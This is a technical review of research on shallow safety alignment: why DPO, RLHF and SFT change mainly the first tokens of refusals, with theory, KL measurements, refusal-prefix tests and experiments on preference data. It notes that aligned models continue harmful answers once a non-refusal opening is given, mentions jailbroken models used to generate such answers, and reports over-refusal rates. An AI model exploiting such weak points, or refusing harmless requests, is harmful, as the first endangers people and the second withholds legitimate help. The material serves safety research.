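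The theorem assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but Lyu and colleagues measured average probabilities of around 0.5 for them. They used the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and averaged over responses to 256 harmful instructions from a dataset that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had released. Lyu and colleagues argue that the result supports a softer version of the assumption, because 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings can express the same thing.

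At a probability of 0.5, $\epsilon$ is also 0.5, and the softmax bound limits the norm of the Jacobian to below 1, which is true of every distribution. If $s$ is the sum of the squared probabilities, the squared norm is at most $s(1-s)$, which never exceeds 1/4, so the norm never exceeds 0.5. The bound of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is below 0.5 only when the probability of the next token is above 0.875. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect small gradients at the measured probability.

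The exact push is more informative. For a token with a probability of 0.5, its length is between 0.5 and 0.71, about a third to a half of the length at the first differing token. Late tokens receive a weaker signal than the opening, as the theory predicts, but there can be enough of them to contribute more in total. The averages also don't show how the probabilities vary. Some tokens may be nearly certain and others very unlikely, in which case a few unlikely ones would supply most of the late gradient.

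The point about different wordings supports the theory only by making it plausible that the model will continue a refusal once it has started one. But the loss is computed on exact tokens. If a refusal continues with "illegal" and the model was equally likely to write "unlawful", training still pushes "illegal" up by 0.5. This teaches the model which word to use but probably does little to make it more willing to refuse. A late gradient can therefore be large and still have almost no effect on safety. Young's theory addresses this possibility directly.

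### Harm information and the harm horizon

Young starts from a score, $\text{Harm}(y)$, that rates every complete response. The conditional expected harm $h_t$ is the average score of the responses that the model would go on to produce from a given beginning:

$$h_t(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_{\le t}\right].$$

The harm information $I_t$ measures how much the choice of token at position $t$ changes that expectation. It is the variance of $h_t$ over the possible tokens at position $t$, averaged over the beginnings the model produces. If the first $k$ tokens determine how harmful a response is, $k$ is called the harm horizon, and the harm information is zero at every later position.

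The training objective in Young's analysis is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where the model samples the responses itself and $\lambda$ sets the weight of harm against the penalty for moving away from the base model. This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward.

A toy model with three-token responses shows how the harm part of this objective behaves. The first token is "Sorry" or "Sure". After "Sure", the second token is either "here" or "but", which starts a refusal. After "Sure here", the third token is "is" or "are". Responses that begin "Sure here" have a harm score of 1, and all others score 0.

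| Position | Possible tokens | Expected harm after each | Harm information | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure (0.8), Sorry (0.2) | 0.9, 0 | 0.130 | 0.144 |
| 2, after "Sure" | here (0.9), but (0.1) | 1, 0 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 3, after "Sure here" | is (0.6), are (0.4) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the gradient of expected harm with respect to the logit of the first token listed. The harm horizon is 2, and the third position receives no gradient even though its token is the least predictable of the three.

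The general proof takes a few lines. Write $s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the score function, the gradient of one token's log-probability. A standard identity gives the gradient of expected harm as $\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)\, s_t]$. Since $s_t$ depends only on the tokens up to position $t$, $h_t$ can replace the full harm score in its term. The score function also averages to zero over the model's own choices, because probabilities always sum to 1:

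$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The contribution of position $t$ is therefore the covariance between $h_t$ and $s_t$, given the earlier tokens. After the horizon, $h_t$ is the same for every possible next token, so this covariance is zero. In the toy model, sampling "is" changes the logit gradient by +0.4 and sampling "are" changes it by −0.6. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these changes cancel because the harm is the same for both tokens.

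A sharp horizon is an idealisation, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero and a model that has begun to comply always has some chance of breaking off. If breaking off makes the response less harmful, later positions keep some harm information $I_t$. For this case, Young gives a bound under which the gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. If a model breaks off once in 10,000 times and this lowers the harm from 1 to 0, the harm information is about 0.0001 and its square root is 0.01.

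Young also derives how far training moves the model from its base. When $\lambda$ is small and each position has its own parameters, the per-token KL divergence is of order $\lambda^2 I_t$, so it vanishes beyond the horizon. Real networks share parameters across positions, so an update aimed at the opening can also shift later predictions. Young predicts in an appendix that such a model will differ from its base at late positions without becoming more likely to start refusing after a harmful beginning. Testing this requires measuring the probability of a late refusal as well as the KL curve.

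### What carries over to DPO

Young counts DPO among the methods the framework covers, but the proof relies on the model sampling its own responses, whereas DPO trains on fixed pairs. If a rejected response reads "Sure here is", DPO pushes the logit of "is" down by 0.4 and that of "are" up by 0.4, with no sampled "are" to cancel the push. The DPO loss also contains no harm score that could make the third token irrelevant. It gives every token of a rejected response the same negative coefficient.

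The cancellation can still occur at the first step of training. Suppose the reference model generated both responses, as in the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, and the judge looked only at harm. Among rejected responses that begin "Sure here", 60% would then continue with "is" and 40% with "are", matching the model's probabilities. All pair weights start at 0.5, so the pushes average to zero after the horizon. With template refusals or responses from another model, the proportions differ from the reference model's probabilities at the outset, so the average is not zero.

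Even for the model's own responses, the balance doesn't last, because the data stay fixed while the model changes. If the probability of "is" drifts to 0.55, the average push on its logit in rejected responses is −0.05, which moves the probability further from the 0.6 in the data. In chosen responses the push is +0.05, which moves it back toward 0.6. DPO can therefore amplify small drifts in the later tokens of compliant responses, even where those tokens have no bearing on harm.

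DPO can also share an optimum with Young's objective. The policy that minimises Young's objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-\lambda \text{Harm}(y)}$. If the first $k$ tokens determine the harm, the exponential factor is the same for every continuation and cancels out of the later next-token probabilities, which remain those of the base model. DPO has the same optimum if its reference is that base model, the comparisons cover all possible responses, and the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with negative harm as the reward. Ideal DPO would therefore leave the next-token probabilities after the first $k$ tokens unchanged.

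Refusal pairs are far from meeting those conditions. A typical dataset has one pair for each harmful prompt, and the refusal is always the preferred response. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, with no finite optimum, and a margin increase from a late token lowers the loss as much as an equal increase from the opening tokens.

DPO and RLHF also differ once the model has learned to refuse. If the probability of "Sure" in the toy model falls from 0.8 to 0.01, the RLHF gradient at position 2 falls from 0.072 to 0.0009, because the model rarely reaches that position. DPO keeps training on the compliant response in every pair, however unlikely that response has become, and only the pair weight reduces its influence. Later tokens should therefore get more signal from DPO on fixed refusal pairs than from the objective in Young's theorem.

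### A penalty for failing to recover

Better optimisation will not help if the objective gives later positions no gradient, so Young adds a term to the objective. The term uses a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that signal a return to safe behaviour. It also needs a separate source of harmful beginnings. At each position $t$ of such a beginning, the term adds a penalty of $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ times the probability that the model's next token is not a recovery token. The penalty's strength is set by $\mu$, and $\gamma \leq 1$ discounts it at later positions.

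Beyond the harm horizon, the optimum has a simple form. If the base model gives recovery tokens a total probability of $p_0$ after some harmful beginning, the trained model gives them

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}\right).$$

With $p_0$ at 0.01 and $\mu$ at 5, the probability of recovery rises to 0.60 if $\gamma$ is 1, but only to 0.015 at position 50 if $\gamma$ is 0.95. When the base model assigns recovery tokens a probability of one in a million, the bonus must reach 13.8 to raise the probability of recovery to 0.5. The formula treats every beginning as a separate problem and weights each equally in the penalty and in the KL term. The effective bonus is larger for beginnings that the model rarely produces itself, because changing what follows them adds little to the KL term.

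Young supports this with proofs but no experiments. The penalty also rewards single tokens, and one suggested recovery token is "I", which can open a refusal or continue a harmful answer. If the first few tokens determine the harm, as in Young's theory, a later refusal cannot reduce it, so there would be no reason to reward one. The penalty makes sense if late recovery does reduce harm but the model attempts it too rarely for ordinary training to reinforce it. Young relates the penalty to existing methods that train models on recovery examples, which allow a more direct test.

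### What the theories share

The concentration on early tokens is not specific to DPO in either theory. The argument from predictability applies to SFT with almost the same formula, and the argument from harm is about RLHF. Bach and colleagues also attribute the concentration to token-by-token training, whether through SFT, RLHF or DPO. One reason they give is that early tokens influence all later predictions, so parameters that affect early positions receive gradient from many terms of the loss. This reasoning needs qualifying for SFT and DPO, where the opening words come from the data. The loss on a later token can change how the model processes "Sorry", but it does not directly reward the model for choosing that word.

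Neither proof relies on the two features that distinguish DPO from SFT on refusals, which are the full-strength push at the first differing token and the pair weight. Lyu and colleagues bound the chosen and rejected gradients separately, so their argument doesn't involve that push, and they use only the fact that the pair weight is below 1. Young's objective doesn't use pairs, so it has neither feature.

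The theories differ on late tokens that are hard to predict but irrelevant to harm, such as the choice between "is" and "are" in the toy model. Under the first theory, these tokens still get a sizeable gradient, while under the second they get none on average. DPO on fixed pairs should behave as the first theory predicts, so its late updates may be substantial even when they do little to make the model safer.

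## Measurements of trained models, token by token

Comparing a chat model with its base model token by token shows where training changed its predictions. In published comparisons, the predictions change most at the start of the response. However, these models went through several kinds of training, and those in the best-known measurement were not trained with DPO.

### KL curves on harmful answers

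In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment. They compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the chat versions that Meta and Google built from them. For each of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse, they generated a compliant answer with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then ran each chat model and its base model over these answers and calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every token position.

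In both model families, the divergence is much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly changed how the models begin their responses.

At position 1, both models have only the request as context. Because the answers are compliant, the context at position 10 also includes nine tokens of a harmful answer, which the chat model would rarely generate itself. A low divergence there means that the chat model continues a harmful answer much as the base model would. It does not measure how much training changed the later words of refusals.

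A low divergence can also hide a change that matters. Suppose training raises the chance of breaking off to refuse from 0.0001 to 0.01 at each position of a harmful answer. If the other probabilities shrink evenly, the divergence at each position is only 0.036, but the chance of breaking off at some point in 50 tokens rises from 0.5% to 39%. Conversely, a change in punctuation or tone may produce a high divergence without affecting safety. Qi and colleagues caution that KL divergence is a neutral measure, which shows that two models differ but not which one is safer.

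### A base model given a refusal prefix

Qi and colleagues also measured how much a refusal prefix affects the harmfulness of responses from a model without safety training. They placed a prefix at the start of the base model's response, let the model continue and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to the HEx-PHI instructions.

| Prefix given to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
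|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

A two-word refusal prefix removes about three quarters of the harmful responses from Llama-2 and nine tenths from Gemma. Longer prefixes remove more, so the first token alone does not determine the outcome. The judge checked for harm, so a rambling continuation that neither refused nor helped would presumably also have counted as safe.

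Llama-2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the benchmark, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. If the Llama-2 base model began 96.1% of its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" and otherwise behaved as before, about 4.7% of its responses would be harmful. With "I cannot" as the prefix, about 18% would be harmful. The actual chat model gave no harmful responses, so learning to open with a refusal could account for most of its safety on these prompts, but probably not all of it.

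The prefix test changes only the text, not the model's parameters, so it shows that a shortcut exists. The evidence that training used the shortcut comes from the KL curves. As one would expect from such a shortcut, these chat models become much more likely to give harmful answers once a response has begun with something other than a refusal.

These measurements are not evidence about DPO in particular, because Meta and Google trained these chat models with SFT and RLHF. Qi and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people writing SFT examples rarely begin to comply and then refuse, and that RLHF rarely reaches harmful continuations once the model refuses. DPO keeps training on harmful continuations, so its KL curve could look different.

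### What declines along the response

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give numbers for a similar curve in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the conference version of their paper on declining gradients. For Llama-3.1-8B on HEx-PHI prompts, the divergence between the aligned and base models falls from about 1.8 at the first token to about 0.5 by the nineteenth.

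A divergence of 0.5 is still substantial. Training would produce it, for example, by raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 and shrinking all the others in proportion. The opening changes most per token, but in a response of several hundred tokens the rest could change more in total. If the divergence fell at a steady rate over the first 19 tokens, it would total about 22 for those tokens, and 44 further tokens at 0.5 each would match that total.

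Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. They used harmful prompts from HEx-PHI, each with the start of a compliant response, and ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset. In the first three positions, they counted 45 base-favored tokens for harmful prompts and 30 for ordinary instructions. From the sixteenth position on, the counts were 35 and 25.

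Bach and colleagues see these base-favored tokens as signs of incomplete safety learning, but the counts are hard to interpret that way. Probabilities must sum to 1, so whenever training makes "Sorry" more likely, some other tokens become less likely and count as base-favored. The count would then be high where training has changed the model a lot. The researchers attribute the high early counts to "training contention" and the remaining later ones to a lack of gradient, so their account fits both high and low counts. If later positions learn less, a direct measure of incomplete learning should rise along the response, but this count falls.

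The count drops by 22% for harmful prompts and by 17% for ordinary ones, so the decline is not specific to harmful prompts either. Part of the difference may come from the compliant beginnings, which only the harmful prompts had. The most frequent base-favored tokens are an end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and other formatting, which chat training changes regardless of what it teaches about safety.

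The counts compare the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the instruct version of Llama-3-8B, which Meta built from a different base model. Some of the measured differences may therefore come from differences between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 rather than from safety training. The size of this effect is unknown. Comparing an instruct model with its own base model would have avoided this problem.

### Whether gradients weaken with position

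Bach and colleagues attribute the decline to gradients that weaken along the response. They say this happens partly because early tokens have shorter dependency chains, so the training signal reaches them less diluted.

This reasoning would suit a recurrent network, which processes text one step at a time and must send the gradient back through every step. The models discussed here are transformers, which pass every position through the same number of layers, so the loss on the hundredth token doesn't travel through a deeper network than the loss on the first. The hundredth token can draw on more earlier text, which gives its gradient more routes but doesn't by itself make the gradient smaller.

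A gradient measurement by Qi and colleagues points to another cause. They used SFT to fine-tune the Llama-2 chat model on 100 pairs of harmful instructions and harmful answers, and recorded the gradient size at each position. The gradients were much larger at the first few tokens, where the loss was also much higher. A chat model trained to refuse assigns a very low probability to the opening of a compliant answer, but a higher one to the continuation once the opening is given. The measurement fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation from predictability, without assuming that gradients generally weaken along the response. However, it was made while SFT was removing refusals, and the gradient sizes could differ when DPO teaches them.

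Evidence from preference training also suggests that gradient size depends more on a token's predictability than on its position. Yoon and colleagues found that unlikely tokens have the largest gradients, and checked where in a response these tokens occur. They called a token low-confidence if its probability was below the average for its response. Throughout training, low-confidence tokens were spread almost evenly across both chosen and rejected responses. If these tokens have large gradients wherever they occur, gradient size is unlikely to decline generally with position.

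However, they measured position as a fraction of the response's length. A tenth of a 200-token response is 20 tokens, so an effect confined to the first three tokens could be invisible in such a chart. Their result is therefore evidence against a gradual decline over the whole response, but it doesn't rule out a peak at the very start of refusals.

A different kind of safety training can also produce a different KL curve. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and rewards them for verifiable results. It reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. The high divergence alone does not show that the later tokens became safer, but it does show that generating text token by token does not always make divergence decline steeply.

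### Training only the surprising tokens

Large gradients don't necessarily improve a model's responses, so Yoon and colleagues tested whether training on the surprising tokens does. They ran SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, on all tokens, on only the low-confidence tokens, and on only the remaining high-confidence tokens. In every case, the model learned to separate chosen from rejected responses on the tokens used for training. But training on only high-confidence tokens brought no improvement or a slight decline on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests. Training on only low-confidence tokens produced better results than training on all tokens.

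ConfPO, the method built on this result, selects about 40% of the tokens at the start of training and just under half by the end. It also works with the DPO loss. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-corrected win rate from 25.4% to 29.4% for a Llama-3 model and from 18.1% to 23.3% for a Mistral model. Using fewer tokens does not by itself explain this kind of gain. Both models did worse when SimPO was applied to a random selection of the same size than when it was applied to all tokens.

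On refusal pairs, ConfPO would reduce the influence of predictable phrases after "Sorry", but it would not single out the opening. If a model already gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the average for the response is 0.6, the method skips "Sorry" and trains on less predictable words later in the response. Yoon and colleagues did not test refusals, so it is unknown whether this would make safety training deeper.

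### SFT, reasoning and ORPO compared

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares training methods on the same base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to find out what the method contributes. The methods are ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that reason about safety before answering, and a preference method called odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). The comparison does not include DPO.

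ORPO uses pairs like DPO's, but has no reference model and includes SFT on the chosen response. Write $\bar p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, where $|y|$ is its length. The loss, as Yoon and colleagues give it in a comparison of preference methods, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar p(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar p(y^+)}{1-\bar p(y^+)} - \log\frac{\bar p(y^-)}{1-\bar p(y^-)}\right).$$

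The first term is the SFT loss averaged over tokens. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards the model for giving the chosen response higher odds than the rejected one. Nguyen and colleagues list $\lambda$ as 0.1.

With that weight, ORPO acts quite differently from DPO at the first differing token. Suppose that both responses have the same length and $\bar p$ is 0.5 for each. Leaving out the common division by length, the push on the logits is

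$$(\mathbf{e}_a - \mathbf{p}) + 0.1\,(\mathbf{e}_a - \mathbf{e}_b),$$

where $a$ is the chosen token and $b$ the rejected one. This is the SFT push plus a tenth of DPO's. If "Sorry" already has a probability of 0.9, ORPO pushes its logit up by 0.2, compared with 0.1 for SFT and 1 for DPO before the pair weight. Results for ORPO at this setting therefore say little about the full-strength push that distinguishes DPO.

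The table gives the percentages of harmful responses on two sets of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, and the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. An AI classifier judged whether responses were harmful, and a response to a harmless prompt counted as an over-refusal if it matched a list of refusal phrases.

| Model | Training | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
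|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
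| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the fewest harmful responses in every column, although its lead over SFT with reasoning on StrongREJECT is within the margin of error for Qwen. SFT gave the highest over-refusal rate for all three models, though for Gemma the difference from ORPO is also within the margin of error. Since SFT doesn't train on rejected responses, a model can learn to refuse harmless requests without them.

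The differences between ORPO and SFT may come from the data as well as the loss. Nguyen and colleagues describe a comparison with matched data, but the two SFT methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless requests from Alpaca. ORPO needs preference pairs, so they built a separate set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO's greater safety could reflect this larger amount of safety data.

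*Beyond Shallow Alignment* also measures a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT with reasoning. This is consistent with ORPO's similarity to SFT at the weight used in the paper. But the direction is computed from activations on whole prompts, and the paper reports no measurements at successive positions of a response. Despite its title, it therefore does not show which method concentrates more of its changes in the opening of a response.

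### Separating DPO from the training before it

Comparing a base model with its finished chat model measures the combined effect of all the training in between. The Llama 3 instruct models went through DPO, but only after SFT and alongside other methods, so a high divergence at the first token could come from any of these stages. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) has the same limitation because it identifies "safety tokens" by comparing the probabilities that instruct models and their base models assign. Identifying these tokens may be useful for protecting a model's safety in later fine-tuning, but this comparison cannot show which stage made them important.

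To isolate the effect of DPO, one would save a model after SFT, train it with DPO on refusal pairs, and measure the divergence between the two versions at each token position. The measurement should cover chosen and rejected responses, because DPO trains on both. Comparison with a matched model that received more SFT on the chosen responses would show how much of the change requires a preference loss.

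Publicly released checkpoints make part of this design possible. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses them to follow OLMo-2, a family of open models, through SFT and then DPO. It measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, while the models write stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

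In another set of checkpoints, DPO lowered the branching factor from 2.35 after SFT to 2.17, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, lowered it to 2.19. These results concern the variety of stories, and refusals may behave differently. But they show that DPO's contribution can change with model size, and that RLHF may narrow outputs as much as DPO does.

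## Experiments that shorten responses or change who wrote them

Comparing finished models shows where predictions changed, but not which property of the training data caused the change. Researchers can test possible causes by altering the preference pairs, training on them and comparing the resulting models. They have shortened responses, drawn them from different models, and compared human-written refusals with generated ones. Most of this work uses general preference data or varies several things at once, so it provides only indirect evidence about refusal prefixes.

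### Reward models trained on shortened responses

If the opening of a response contains most of the preference signal, training on openings alone should work about as well as training on whole responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Xuan Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this by keeping only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in every chosen and rejected response. They used three datasets made up mostly of general preferences (Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow) and a fourth, SHP, in which people wrote the responses.

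They trained a reward model on each version of the data, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the whole benchmark and for its safety questions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
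| Skywork | All | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| | Safety | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback | All | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| | Safety | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow | All | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| | Safety | 67.3 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| SHP | All | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| | Safety | 79.1 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 |

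Half of each response was enough to match or nearly match the results from the full data. With only a quarter, overall accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. The large improvement for RLHFlow at 50% came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while safety accuracy fell slightly.

With Skywork, cutting responses to a quarter of their length lowered scores by 2 points on safety questions and 21 points on ordinary chat. With UltraFeedback, safety fell more than chat, by 7 points compared with 3. The Skywork result is what one might expect if the opening usually shows whether a response is safe, but the UltraFeedback result doesn't fit that explanation.

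Accuracy also held up on SHP, where humans wrote the responses, which suggests that the early signal is not just a by-product of language models writing from left to right. Length may explain part of this accuracy. Each response keeps the same share of its own tokens, so the longer response in a pair stays longer, and a reward model can still learn to prefer length from the shortened data.

A quarter of a response is also much longer than a refusal prefix. In a 300-token response it would be 75 tokens, whereas "I'm sorry, but I can't" takes about seven. Xuan Qi and colleagues tested shorter portions only in a separate experiment on UltraFeedback, with reward models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The models' average accuracy fell from 88% with full responses to 79.5% with a fifth of each response and 70.5% with a tenth, which is only about half as far above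 the 50% expected from guessing as the full-response accuracy.

### DPO on shortened responses

For DPO, Xuan Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork pairs and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Win rate (%) | Before DPO | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for length | 21.45 | 24.90 | 25.19 | 24.85 | 23.51 | 21.13 |
| Uncorrected | 22.37 | 23.92 | 24.15 | 23.57 | 23.43 | 20.96 |

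DPO on the first 40% or 50% of each response did about as well as DPO on full responses. At 25% the benefit disappeared, although a reward model trained on the same shortened data still reached 70% accuracy. The start of a response can therefore contain enough information to rank it against another, but not enough for DPO to improve the model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 24% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and differences of a point or less between truncation lengths mean little.

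Xuan Qi and colleagues also tested the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times a response's log-probability gain over the reference model. They used a Llama 3 model trained with repeated rounds of DPO, with its SFT checkpoint as the reference. They shortened the Skywork responses and measured how often the chosen response had a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. They plot this accuracy without listing values, and describe it as already high for the initial part of a response and rising as more text is included.

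This accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive at the cut. Suppose the margin is 1 after the first tenth of a response and 20 at the end. The pair counts as correct at both points, even though 95% of the margin came after the first tenth. Accuracy can therefore be high at the beginning even if most of the learning is later in the response.

The same two models differ only in DPO training, so comparing them measures its effect more directly than comparing base and chat models, which also differ in SFT and RLHF. On 1,000 general instructions, the KL divergence between the two was high at the first tokens of the responses and then dropped considerably. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, found a similar decline between instruct models and their DPO-trained versions in the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo families. Both comparisons used ordinary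 instructions, so DPO can change the start of responses most even when no refusals are involved.

Xuan Qi and colleagues then let the DPO model write the first tokens and the SFT model write the rest. For a given divergence from the SFT model, these responses received a higher reward than responses written by blending the two models' predictions at every token. The SFT model evidently continued the DPO model's openings well, much as a base model continues a refusal prefix.

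Shao and colleagues also report that the average probability of later tokens was as high as 0.9 in their samples, compared with the 0.5 that Lyu and colleagues measured in base models. At 0.9, it takes 50 to 100 later positions across both responses to match what the first differing token adds to the margin per unit step, compared with two to four at 0.5. Some later tokens are still unlikely, but the average suggests that the opening's share of the update can be much greater in a model that has already had instruction training.

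Their own method is a gradual version of truncation. It multiplies the contribution of the token at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.98, the hundredth token would have 13% of its usual weight. They report gains of 5.9 to 8.8 points over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and attribute them to the greater emphasis on early tokens. They also note that the decay reduces length bias, so better openings may not account for the whole improvement.

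Truncation experiments show what a model can learn without the later text, but not how DPO divides its learning when that text is present. For refusals, the corresponding test would be to cut both responses after about ten tokens, but the safety results above come from reward models trained on much longer stretches of mostly general data.

### Training on a model's own responses

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts the same and the responses whole, but varied where the chosen and rejected responses came from. They used six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with SFT on a mixture of UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, then with DPO ($\beta = 0.1$) on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

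They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. They also report a keyword measure, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Judged fully harmful | No refusal phrase |
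|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people, from the dataset | Model's own | 56.5 | 85.7 |
| From a larger model | Model's own | 54.8 | 85.0 |
| From GPT-4o | Model's own | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| Best of six models | Worst of six models | 28.3 | 63.2 |
| Preferred by people, from the dataset | Rejected by people, from the dataset | 25.7 | 73.7 |
| Best of eleven models | Worst of eleven models | 22.2 | 36.3 |
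| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3 | 54.2 |

A reward model picked the two responses in the rows with "best" and "worst". Training on a model's own responses gave the lowest attack rate for all six models, although for three of them the nearest alternative was within 3 points, or 3 responses out of 100. Wang and colleagues got the same overall result with prompts from HH-RLHF. The source of the responses made little difference on five general benchmarks.

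The three worst arrangements also mark the model's own response as rejected without checking whether it is worse. If the model had refused safely, DPO would train it against that refusal. The chosen response may also be harmful, since Kumar and colleagues' AI judge rated most of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. Some of the poor results may therefore come from wrong labels rather than from mixing sources. The results don't include attack rates before DPO, so it is unclear whether these arrangements made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

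The comparison between training on a model's own responses and training on responses from the pool of eleven models is better controlled, because a reward model chose the pairs in both cases. Models trained on the pool used refusal phrases in about 64% of responses, compared with 46% for models trained on their own, yet the judge rated more of their responses fully harmful, so frequent refusal phrases were not a reliable sign of safety. In one example, Llama-2 trained on its own responses answered a request for hacking code with "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform", while the version trained on the pool began with "Sorry, but I can't".

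### When the source gives away the label

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to shortcuts. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the trained model wrote every rejected one, the model can lower the loss by learning to write more like GPT-4o, whether or not its answers become safer. A linear classifier separated these chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly. When both came from the model itself, the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped much more.

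The DPO loss supports the same conclusion. It fell to nearly zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, but fell slowly when the model's own responses were. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a loss of 0.05 requires a margin of about 30, far more than the first token is likely to supply, so much of the margin probably came from differences spread throughout the responses. Only 23% of the responses from models trained on GPT-4o's responses contained a refusal phrase, which is also evidence against a refusal prefix being the main shortcut. A margin of 30 also shrinks the pair weight, which leaves little signal for learning anything else.

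Easy separation is not always a defect, because a classifier could also tell the responses apart in a perfect set of refusal pairs, where one response refuses and the other complies. Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack rates where separation was moderate. When the responses were very hard to separate, the difference in safety may have been too weak or inconsistent to teach the model much.

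Three controls tested possible shortcuts by removing cues from the pairs that combined human-preferred responses with the model's own. The attack rate was 51% before these changes. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%. Keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. Removing stray speaker labels, list symbols and other formatting gave 60%. With 100 test requests, the standard error is about 5 points, so the two 2-point changes are well within the noise. None of these controls changed the opening words.

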